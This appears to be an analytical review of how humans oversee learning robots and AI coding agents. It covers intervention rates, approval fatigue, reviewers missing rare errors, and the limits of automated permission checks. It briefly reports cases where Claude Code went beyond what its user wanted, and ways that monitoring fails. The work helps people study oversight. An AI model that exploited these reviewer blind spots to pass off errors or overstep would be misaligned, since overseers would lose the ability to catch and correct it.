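A robot that learns by trial and error has to start again after each attempt, and a person usually has to put everything back in place. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together in simulation, one to do the task and one, the reset policy, to undo it. Before each action, the reset policy estimates how well it could return to the start afterwards. If the estimate is too low, the program blocks the action and starts a reset. It calls for a manual reset only after the reset policy has failed several times.

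On a puck-pushing task, this method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training while needing half as many manual resets. On a task with a running figure that could jump off a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many and earned a higher reward. Much of the reduction came from avoiding actions that the agent could not undo. In a small grid world, a stricter threshold for blocking actions cut manual resets by 78% without slowing learning.

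An agent that cannot tell when it is stuck still needs someone to watch it. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated agents to recognise when they could not recover, for example after knocking an object off the table, and to ask for a reset. A person teaches the agents by labelling past states as reversible or irreversible. This takes few labels, because every state after the first irreversible one is also irreversible. The program requests a label for the middle state of a run, then for the middle of whichever half contains the change from reversible to irreversible, and so on. A run of 100,000 steps needs about 17 labels.

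On two tasks with a simulated robot arm, the agents needed 80 and 124 resets in training, or roughly one for every 25,000 steps. They asked for help less often as training went on. These counts don't include the labels the agents also needed, about 1,000 and 2,000. An agent that mistakes an irreversible state for a reversible one may ask for help very late.

*ThriftyDAgger* (2021) gives the robot a limited number of interventions to use in states that look unfamiliar or risky. The number used partly reflects the limit the designers set, so it is a poor measure of how much help the robot needed.

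### Going back and trying again

*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found recoveries in only 3.7% of episodes sampled from DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations. To record recoveries, its method has a person take over when a robot is about to fail, move it back to a familiar position and then complete that part of the task. The robot learns from these recordings by imitation, without reinforcement learning.

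With five hours of data, the trained robot hung a shirt on a hanger and put it on a rack in 78% of trials. On similar tasks, one earlier system reached 75% with 89 hours of data and another reached about 64% with 116 hours, though they used different models.

A simple calculation shows why going back helps so much. Suppose that each attempt at one part of a task succeeds with probability $p$, and that after a failed attempt the robot gets back to a position from which it can try again with probability $g$. If every attempt has the same chance, the probability $S$ of eventually succeeding satisfies $S = p + (1-p)\,g\,S$, so

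$$S = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)\,g}.$$

With $p = 60\%$, a robot that never recovers from a failed attempt succeeds 60% of the time, and one that recovers nine times in ten succeeds 94% of the time. Hanging the shirt has five parts. If all five had these odds, recovery would raise the chance of completing the whole task from 8% to 72% without making the robot better at any single attempt.

Hu and colleagues found that, across rounds of training, policies with more recovery attempts in their successful runs also succeeded more often. This fits the calculation, but the later policies had also learned from more data of every kind. Because the amount of human data was the same in each round, the experiment shows how much an hour of human help can improve reliability, but not whether the need for help declines.

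### Learning from practice on real robots

The company Physical Intelligence combined human corrections with reinforcement learning. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in $\pi^*_{0.6}$, describe a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It improves at a task in repeated rounds:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure and, in some attempts, takes over to correct a mistake.
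2. A second model learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. An action that improves this prediction by enough gets a positive label, and other actions get a negative one. Human corrections always get a positive label.
3. The main model learns to imitate all the recorded actions, with the label as part of its input. In use, the input always has a positive label, so the model favours the better kind of action.

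On the two hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, practice on the robot roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled successes per hour. In one demonstration, the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight.

The robots improved at some tasks without human corrections. When folding T-shirts and shorts, they made 300 attempts per round without corrections. Their success rate passed 90% after the first round, and after two rounds they had 50% more successes per hour than at the start. In another test, the robot practised folding one T-shirt with its collar facing up, also without corrections, and reached a 97% success rate.

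Assembling boxes took more human help. Each of the two rounds had 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with interventions. Because these counts didn't change, we can't tell from them whether the robot came to need less help. Amin and colleagues note that the system still depends on people to label outcomes, intervene and reset the scene.

Two projects in 2026 extended this approach to groups of robots. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) trained one policy with reinforcement learning on autonomous runs and human interventions from 16 robots. The policy reached an average success rate of 95% on eight tasks and improved most on the long ones.

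*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) went further and stopped collecting human corrections partway through training. The robots first learned from demonstrations and corrections, then from their own successful runs. When a run failed, a program took up to three seconds of video and joint positions from shortly before the run ended and searched for similar moments in successful runs. The policy then trained more often on the actions from those moments. The table shows failure rates over 120 trials per task, on two robots that had not contributed training data.

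| Task | After human corrections | After learning from the robots' own runs | Robots used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 1.7% | 0.8% | 16 |
| Folding clothes | 14.2% | 1.7% | 16 |
| Charging a phone | 40.0% | 2.5% | 16 |
| Assembling a stool | 18.3% | 6.7% | 32 |
| Packaging a phone | 20.8% | 1.7% | 96 |
| **Average** | **19.0%** | **2.7%** | |

Six people operating the robots by remote control failed about 19% of the time on the same tasks, so further human corrections might have added little. The method needs enough robots, because with only eight it made the policies for stool assembly and phone packaging worse than at the start. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from learning to recover, since a similar moment in a successful run may show the robot recovering from a mistake or never making one.

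A great deal of human work remained. In one day of phone packaging, the 96 robots completed 9,834 episodes in 660 robot-hours, or about 15 per robot-hour. Operators monitored safety, labelled every episode and reset the scene each time. The labelling and resetting would hardly decrease as the failure rate fell, because successful episodes need both too.

### A test of the recovery system

*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to isolating how recovery affects human intervention. It starts from HIL-SERL, a reinforcement-learning method in which a person watches the robot practise and takes over when necessary, and adds a system meant to do part of that person's job.

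The system estimates how close the robot is to completing the task. If progress stalls or reverses for long enough, the system searches a memory of earlier interventions for a similar situation and finds a better position that the robot reached later in that run. A separate recovery policy then steers the robot towards a position like that one. A brief setback does not trigger a recovery, because progress often seems to reverse while a robot lines up a part or changes its grip.

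The researchers compared the methods on five tasks with one robot arm, including inserting a memory module into a computer and folding a towel. They measured the share of training steps that a person controlled and the success rate after training.

| Training method | Steps under human control | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 34.3% | 81% |
| HIL-SERL with an earlier recovery method | 24.6% | 77% |
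| HIL-SERL with UniIntervene | 14.6% | 88% |

The system reduced human control by 57%, and by at least 47% on every task. This is good evidence that automatic recovery can replace human corrections, because the comparison kept the tasks, the robot and the basic learning method the same. The gain in success is less certain, because each method had 100 test runs in total and a difference of seven successes could be due to chance.

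The result covers training but not later use, and it counts only the steps under human control. It leaves out the time a person spent watching in case the system failed, and the human work behind the earlier interventions in the system's memory. The system both detects trouble and repairs it, so the comparison does not show which saved more work. A successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), lets the recovery system learn alongside the robot but keeps a human override.

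*HiFun* (2026) reports that when robots were trained on six dexterous tasks, the intervention rate fell towards zero within an hour on all of them. The rate stayed high with HIL-SERL, even with the same controls for intervening. The intervention rate is more informative here than the success rate during training, which counts runs that a person rescued as successes.

### The count depends on the rule for stepping in

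These numbers also depend on when people intervene. In *BEE* (2026), operators took over only when the robot was about to fail in a way it could not recover from by itself. Most of their corrections came in the phase of each task where the robot makes contact and needs the most precision. An operator who stepped in at the first sign of trouble would intervene more often with the same robot.

Some rules about when to intervene make the number of interventions fall by design. Under the standard procedure in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), operators complete the task for the robot in the first three to five episodes. In later episodes, they let it explore alone after a serious deviation and step in early only if such deviations keep happening. Interventions would therefore drop after the first few episodes even if the robot had learned nothing. The rule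 is reasonable, since the researchers found that too much help could slow learning, but it makes the number of interventions a poor measure of progress on its own.

Some interventions are also unnecessary or unhelpful. *Q-OIL* (2026) asked eight people who knew how to operate robots to supervise a simulated one. They tended to step in when it stopped making progress. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the comparison, when judged against a fully trained policy. These operators often fell short of the expert that DAgger's theory assumes. Stepping in less would have prevented some bad corrections, but also some useful ones.

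### Coding agents: fewer interventions per session

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) includes figures on its own staff's use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Claude itself judged how complex each session was and whether the session succeeded.

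The two trends are encouraging together. People could intervene less by neglecting their work, but then success would probably not rise. However, the trends may describe different sessions, because the success rate is for the hardest category of task and the intervention figure is an average per session.

Figures from Claude Code's users in general show people changing how they supervise. By default, the agent asks for approval before each action, but users can let it approve its actions automatically. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often. The share of turns with an interruption rose from 5% among users with about ten sessions to around 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops.)

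The rise in interruptions is small compared with the number of approvals that automatic approval removes. Anthropic's later study of Claude Code found that a typical session has about four turns, with around ten actions in each. Approving every action would therefore take about 40 decisions per session, while interrupting 9% of turns takes about one decision every three sessions. These counts don't measure how closely people watch while the agent runs.

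Researchers may also use "intervention" for different things. If people interrupt 9% of turns, a session would need 60 turns to reach 5.4 interruptions. The staff figure of 5.4 must therefore include other kinds of human input or come from unusually long sessions.

According to Anthropic, users most often interrupted agents to supply missing technical context or a correction (about 32% of interruptions), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Users also interrupted because they had already received enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed the requirements (5%). Better self-recovery could prevent some interruptions in the first two groups but would do little to reduce the other three.

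Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering test results or other diagnostic information (21%). In the billing job, the agent could have prevented the London error by asking whether all the old records used New York time. But people have to answer these questions, so an agent that asks more can take more of their time even if they interrupt it less. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask needlessly or at the wrong moments.

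### Longer runs and irreversible actions

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase did not jump when new models came out, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may have come to trust the agent more, given it more ambitious work, or benefited from improvements to the software around it. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter, while the number of users was doubling.

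Later data from Jellyfish, a company that analyses software teams' work, also cover Claude Code. *AI Agent Autonomy* classes supervision as low if a person is active for no more than 30% of a turn. Supervision was low in 9% of ordinary turns and 83% of the longest ones. The measure makes such a result likely, since four minutes of attention are 40% of a ten-minute turn but only 4% of a 100-minute one. The data also cannot distinguish an interruption from a message that adds information. Some long turns were mostly waiting, including one in which an agent ran for more than three hours while an automated build and test process finished.

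Anthropic also examined about a million actions by agents that other companies built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, and both figures are probably too high. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

That share is small for a single action, but it adds up over a long run. If every action had the same independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of 100-step runs would contain at least one irreversible action. In practice, some agents probably take many and others none. Most irreversible actions are presumably correct, so 0.8% is not the share of errors that an agent cannot undo. But people have to intervene before these actions to prevent a mistake, and a fall in the average number of interventions does not show whether people still check them.

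### Less time spent fixing code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions devoted mainly to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. A drop like this would follow if agents were making fewer errors or fixing them before anyone had to ask.

However, the number of these sessions may not have fallen. If it had stayed the same while the number of other sessions roughly doubled, their share would still have dropped from 33% to 19%. The share of sessions spent operating software did rise, from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing documents and analysing data rose from about 10% to 20%. Anyone could also have written the broken code, possibly years before the user had an agent.

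The study also looked at sessions that ran into trouble, such as an error, a failed test, repeated attempts or a complaint from the user. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task rather than their general skill as a programmer. A session counted as a verified success only if there was firm evidence, such as passing tests.

| Outcome of troubled sessions | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 4% | 15% |
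| At least partial success | 60% | about 80% |

These figures adjust for the type and estimated value of the work, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software. Across all sessions, the verified success rate was 15% for novices and about twice that for experts, so the relative gap between them is wider when something goes wrong. Novices also abandoned 19% of their failed or troubled work without any code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

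Recovery in everyday use therefore seems to depend on the person as well as the agent. An expert who reads the billing job's error might know about the London server, while a novice might ask the agent to try again. A developer who measures only how often sessions succeed after something goes wrong could easily credit the agent with repairs that its users made possible.

The effect of expertise is uncertain because Claude rated users' expertise from the same transcripts that showed how the sessions went. One criterion was whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user, so a person with an easy problem may look more expert. Most of the gain from expertise was between novices and intermediate users, with little further improvement among experts.

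### Did better recovery cause the decline?

The fall from 5.4 interventions to 3.3 could have happened without any improvement in recovery. Let $n$ be the number of steps in a session, $\varepsilon$ the chance of an error at each step, $\rho$ the share of errors that the agent repairs, and $d$ the share of unrepaired errors that lead a person to step in. Let $c$ be the number of interventions for other reasons, such as a change of plan. The average number of interventions is then

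$$I = n\,\varepsilon\,(1-\rho)\,d + c.$$

Suppose a session has 200 steps and a 3% error rate, the agent repairs 55% of its errors, and people intervene to fix the rest. That makes 2.7 interventions for errors. If people also intervene 2.7 times for other reasons, the total is 5.4. Any one of the changes in the table would reduce that total to 3.3.

| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
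| Errors that the agent repairs | 55% | 90% |
| Errors per step | 3% | 0.67% |
| Unrepaired errors that people respond to | 100% | 22% |
| Steps per session | 200 | 44 |
| Interventions for other reasons | 2.7 | 0.6 |

The starting values are invented, but models, software, users and tasks did all change between August and December, so any mixture of these explanations could be right. Users may have learned to write clearer instructions, which would reduce errors and later changes of plan. The software may have asked for fewer approvals or handled routine failures automatically.

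The doubled success rate makes it less likely that people simply responded to fewer errors, because more of the hardest tasks should then have failed. But Claude judged success from the transcript, where a silent error like the one in the billing job may not appear. Success on hard tasks could also have risen because the agent made fewer errors, which seems to have been the larger effect when Li and Cai trained a model with ordinary outcome rewards.

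A direct test would compare two versions of an agent, trained from the same model and running in the same software, only one of which had practised repairs. Two groups of similar users would each use one version on the same tasks, and researchers would record the errors, repairs and interventions in both groups. UniIntervene comes close to this for robots. The two coding-agent studies are observational, and neither tries to separate the effect of self-recovery from that of the other changes.

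### Harder tasks can use up the savings

If agents need less help with a given task, people may give them harder ones. Suppose an easy task takes two interventions, a hard one takes ten, and 20% of tasks are hard. The average is 3.6 interventions per task. A better agent needs half as many interventions on each kind of task, but if people now make 65% of their tasks hard, the average is still 3.6, and a chart of interventions per session would show no progress.

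An easier mix of tasks can just as easily look like improvement. If the agent did not improve but the share of hard tasks fell from about 43% to 16%, the average would drop from 5.4 to 3.3. Averages are therefore hard to interpret unless the tasks being compared are similarly difficult.

Some evidence suggests that people did give agents more demanding work. In the June study, Anthropic estimated what each session's work would have cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27% between October and April. It also rose within particular kinds of work, by about 43% for building software and 32% for fixing it, so the increase was not just a shift from one kind of work to another. The estimates are rough, and more valuable tasks are not always harder to supervise. But the February study found more interruptions on complex tasks, and suggests that experienced users may interrupt more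 partly because they take on harder work.

More ambitious work need not cancel the whole drop in interventions. If interventions grew in proportion to the value of the work, a 27% rise in value would take the average from 3.3 to about 4.2, still well below the earlier 5.4. Staff may also have already been attempting more ambitious work while their interventions fell, in which case the agent improved by more than the 39% drop suggests. None of these studies includes figures for interventions, difficulty and working time for the same group of users, so the size of the effect remains a guess.

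As with severe errors, more work can offset a lower intervention rate. At 3.3 interventions per session, a person who runs 64% more sessions than before still intervenes the same number of times in total. Their overall oversight work is therefore no lower, even if each hour of agent work needs less of it.

Robot developers face the same choice. Each policy in *Learning from Fleet Experience* is specific to one task and began with human demonstrations and corrections. A factory that keeps its robots packing phones can stop having people correct them once the failure rate is low enough. If it uses the time saved to teach the robots to pack a new product, people have to start demonstrating and correcting again.

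## How well people catch errors that have become rare

An agent that repairs most of its own mistakes leaves its reviewer with long stretches of correct work and an occasional serious fault. People tend to be bad at this kind of checking. They miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and they pay less attention to a machine that has been reliable. They also lose skills they no longer practise.

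### Rare targets are easier to miss

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search pictures of objects for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the pictures did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

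When targets are rare, people seem to give up each search sooner and need stronger evidence before reporting one. They also typically raise fewer false alarms, as Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches where targets appeared in 10% or 50% of trials and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering.

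Experts show the same effect. In breast-cancer screening, specialists missed 30% of a set of cancers during ordinary clinical work but only 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Wolfe, one of the study's researchers, warns in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over this effect. Reminding yourself that a rare target is important does not solve the problem.

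*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) challenged the original experiment by letting people correct their previous answer. They caught many of their misses, because they had noticed the target but answered too quickly. Later attempts to remove the effect have often failed, though, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as particularly stubborn. Letting someone take back a hasty approval of an agent's action would help only if the action had not yet run or could be undone.

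### Fewer errors, and fewer missed

Suppose that a person reviews 1,000 pieces of an agent's work, and that Wolfe's miss rates apply.

| Share of work with an error | Errors | Miss rate | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 465 | 35 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 7 | 3 |

The reviewer now misses a much larger share of errors, but far fewer get through. Even a reviewer who missed all ten errors would let through fewer than before. With $N$ items, an error rate of $p$ and a miss rate of $m$, the number of missed errors is $Npm$. This number rises only if $m$ grows by a larger factor than $p$ shrinks, and here $p$ fell fiftyfold while $m$ rose about fourfold. Reviewing also becomes less productive, because the reviewer used to find an error in about every second item and now finds one in every 143.

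The better agent can still do more harm in total. This happens if people give it more than about 12 times as much work, or if the average missed error costs more than about 12 times as much as before. The second condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because agents tend to repair minor errors first. Suppose that five of the original 500 errors were severe, and that the agent has learned to avoid or repair only minor ones:

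| | Minor errors missed | Severe errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 495 minor and 5 severe, 7% missed | 34.65 | 0.35 |
| 5 minor and 5 severe, 30% missed | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The expected number of missed severe errors has more than quadrupled, although the agent makes no more severe errors than before. If a severe error does more than 29 times as much harm as a minor one, the total harm from missed errors has increased.

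This reversal depends on reviewers responding to how common errors are overall, but they may respond instead to how common each kind is. Players of an airport security game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. In the example, severe errors occur in 0.5% of items with either agent. A reviewer who responded only to that rate would miss them equally often with both, and the better agent would give the better result.

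All these numbers come from searches of images, where a target is visible to anyone who looks at the right spot. A reviewer may look right at an error in a program and not recognize it, so the miss rates for agents' work could be quite different.

### Attention and skill

Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation*, cited evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. This limit applies most directly to someone watching an agent live. A person who reads the finished log is more like a radiologist, who can look at each image until ready to move on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes.

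Bainbridge also observed that when a person has to take over, something unusual has usually gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than normal but has had little recent practice. Operators who run a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its current state. Someone called into an agent's run at step 300 hasn't had that time to prepare. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training people.

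Bainbridge also warned that an automatic controller can "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it until the problem is too large to control. Similarly, an agent that restarts a crashing server every hour keeps the website running but may keep anyone from learning that the server has a memory leak. She recommended that automatic systems themselves monitor unusual changes and that they fail in obvious ways.

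Her paper is an analysis rather than an experiment, but much experimental work followed. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed that work in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete for attention. A developer who starts an agent and then turns to other work is in this position.

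Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between the degree of automation and how well people performed. More automation tended to improve routine performance, when the automation worked (average correlation 0.51), but worsen performance after it failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). The pattern was stronger in experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions (0.68 and −0.90), but the −0.90 average comes from only two experiments.

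Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only nine experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think differ from simple systems in kind, not just in degree. The experiments measured how well people took over a task that the automation had stopped doing. A silent error is harder in one respect, because the person gets no signal that they need to take over.

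### Approving an agent's commands

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many harmless ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of it. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to join a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

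Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop looks like fatigue, although testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to approve requests from the start. Fatigue cannot be the main reason testers approved the command, since about 83% approved it even early on.

One reason may be that the testers had little at stake, since they were working in a test environment with no code of their own to lose. Another may be that people can't easily tell from a request what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, 105 of which involved user review. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it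 authorizes whatever code the script contains.

People do push back when they can judge the question. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans. Most of the approved commands are presumably safe, so the high approval rate alone does not show carelessness. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than growing trust.

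Anthropic was testing an automated check as a replacement for these requests, and the check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it let through. In this test, having people review the commands that passed the check would have added almost nothing, raising the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product, and commands written to be clearly dangerous may be easier for an automated check to catch. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Most of the misses Anthropic examined came from misjudging what the user had agreed to, rather than from failing to detect the danger. The company advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves.

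### Reviewing finished code

The billing job would have passed any such check on its commands, because the company had asked for the records to be converted. Someone had to notice that the result was wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people notice such errors. In the study, 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and had a silent defect that the tests did not catch in the other two. The instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functions.

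Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

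Participants did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but in only 40 did they check for a risk specific to the task. The check produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, and the participant understood that evidence in 30. The most common failure was checking too generally, such as by asking the agent to check its own code.

Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many defects people fixed. One interviewee said that relying on agents had eroded their programming skill. If this happens to others, reviewers may get worse at catching defects as they get more used to agents. However, the study did not follow anyone over time, and it had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

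These errors were also not rare, since two thirds of the tasks contained a defect. The low-prevalence effect suggests that people would do worse in ordinary use, but professionals reviewing code they know and care about might do better. The share of participants who fixed the defect ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of AI-written code submissions, lists reviewers' fatigue and over-reliance on automation among the subjects that still need controlled and field studies.

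### Do repaired errors help a reviewer?

The log of the billing job shows a crash at step 42 and its repair. A reviewer might see the crash as a reminder that the agent makes mistakes, or the repair as evidence that it fixes them.

Some evidence suggests that visible errors make people more careful. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 11 defects in the second case came from only six people, and overall the participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one (40% against 39%). If the effect is real, it wears off quickly, so a crash at step 42 would do little to make a reviewer suspicious of step 90.

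Research on visual search gives reasons to expect harm. People who have found one target tend to miss a second. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this satisfaction of search and describes it as an important topic in medical imaging. A reviewer who finds the missed line and confirms its repair may likewise feel that the job is done. Adding frequent targets of one kind also does not seem to help people find rare ones of another. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried this in 2007 as one of seven possible remedies for the low-prevalence effect, and that it did not help.

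People can also accept a wrong answer because the log makes the agent's work look sound. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people checking the work of an agent that uses a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. In a second study, people who wrongly accepted an answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants in that study caught 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the process and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though the tasks were not the same.

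None of these experiments compared the same log with and without its repaired errors, so we don't know how seeing repairs affects a reviewer. It probably helps them judge how error-prone an agent is, but not find its silent errors. A count of repairs at the top of the log would help with that judgment without filling the rest of the log with problems that no longer matter. The log should still flag repeated repairs of the same fault, which may indicate the camouflage that Bainbridge described.

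### Remedies that researchers have tested

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and the only one that improved the detection of rare targets was interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. Having two people search together did not help, and neither did forcing people to answer more slowly.

The bursts also caused more false alarms, which matter more when errors are rare. Suppose the bursts cut the miss rate from 30% to 10% but made the reviewer wrongly reject an extra 2% of correct work. In a batch of 1,000 items with ten errors, the reviewer would catch two more errors and send back about 20 more correct items. This trade-off is worthwhile if a missed error does more harm than ten needless investigations.

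Planted errors can create such bursts in an agent's work. A company could show reviewers a false command, as Anthropic did, without running it, and tell them afterwards whether they had caught it. This would at least measure how attentive they are. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it. Reviewers should therefore probably know that some errors are planted.

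In the closest test with a coding agent, again by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants were shown their results after the first three tasks. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, while their confidence hardly changed. They targeted their checks better and understood the results better, but did not check more often. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so some of the improvement may be due to practice.

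Incentives can also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards made people faster and more accurate at finding rare targets, although prevalence had a stronger effect than reward. Another approach is to return control to the operator from time to time, which *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes as a well-established way to prevent complacency. A developer could do this by writing some of the code by hand, although this would use up some of the time the agent saves.

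According to a NASA presentation, greater transparency can reduce the harm from automation failures without giving up the benefits of automation. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a version of this idea in their third study by adding a summary of requirements and assumptions to the agent's log, with links to the relevant steps. Twelve people each judged four answers with the summary and four with the ordinary display. Half of the answers were wrong.

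Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the summary, or two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that both gains came from accepting correct answers. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. They found errors faster with the summary (in 230 seconds on average, down from 271), but they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside requirements were partly responsible. A requirement got a tick whenever the agent logged it as complete, even if it was not.

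Such a summary could still have saved the billing job, but only if the agent had noticed its assumption about time zones and listed it.

Automated reviewers may direct people's attention to the wrong problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers worked with reviews written by a language model. The developers found more minor problems with these reviews than without them, but they did not find more of the serious ones or save time.

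## When to check and when to step in

People miss many rare errors, so it matters when they check. A supervisor has to decide whether to interrupt an agent after an error, how often to check its work when nothing seems wrong, and which actions need approval in advance. Making the agent more reliable changes each decision by a different amount.

### Wait or step in?

Suppose a person notices an agent's error and can either step in now or wait to see whether the agent recovers. Let $p$ be the chance that it recovers by itself, $C$ the cost of an interruption, and $D$ the extra damage if the person waits and the agent does not recover. Stepping in now costs $C$. Waiting costs nothing if the agent recovers. If it doesn't, the person has to step in anyway, and the total cost is $C + D$. Stepping in at once is therefore better when

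$$C < (1-p)(C+D), \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{D}{D+C}.$$

Suppose an interruption takes an engineer five minutes. If waiting risks one more minute of wasted work, the threshold is 1/6, so the engineer should usually wait. If waiting risks an hour of extra damage, the threshold is 60/65, or about 92%, and the engineer should step in unless the chance of recovery is higher than that. When the next step could permanently destroy data, $D$ is so large that waiting is almost never worthwhile.

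*When to Intervene?* estimates $p$. Its October 2026 dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,403 errors from 1,259 agent runs. Two AI models marked the errors independently, and three researchers checked every one. Agents recovered from 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks, such as editing spreadsheets, and 32.8% of those in web tasks. The table shows the recovery rates by model.

| Model and tasks | Errors per run | Share recovered | Unrecovered errors per run |
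|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, web | 0.74 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

The web figure may be too low, because those records had no screenshots and the annotators may have been unable to confirm some recoveries.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 left about a third as many unrecovered errors per run as the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It made about half as many errors and failed to recover from 34% of them, compared with 54% for the older model. Making fewer errors contributed slightly more to the improvement than recovering from a larger share of them. The gap in recovery rates was about the same on tasks where all three desktop models made errors. The two Claude models differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show what reinforcement learning contributed.

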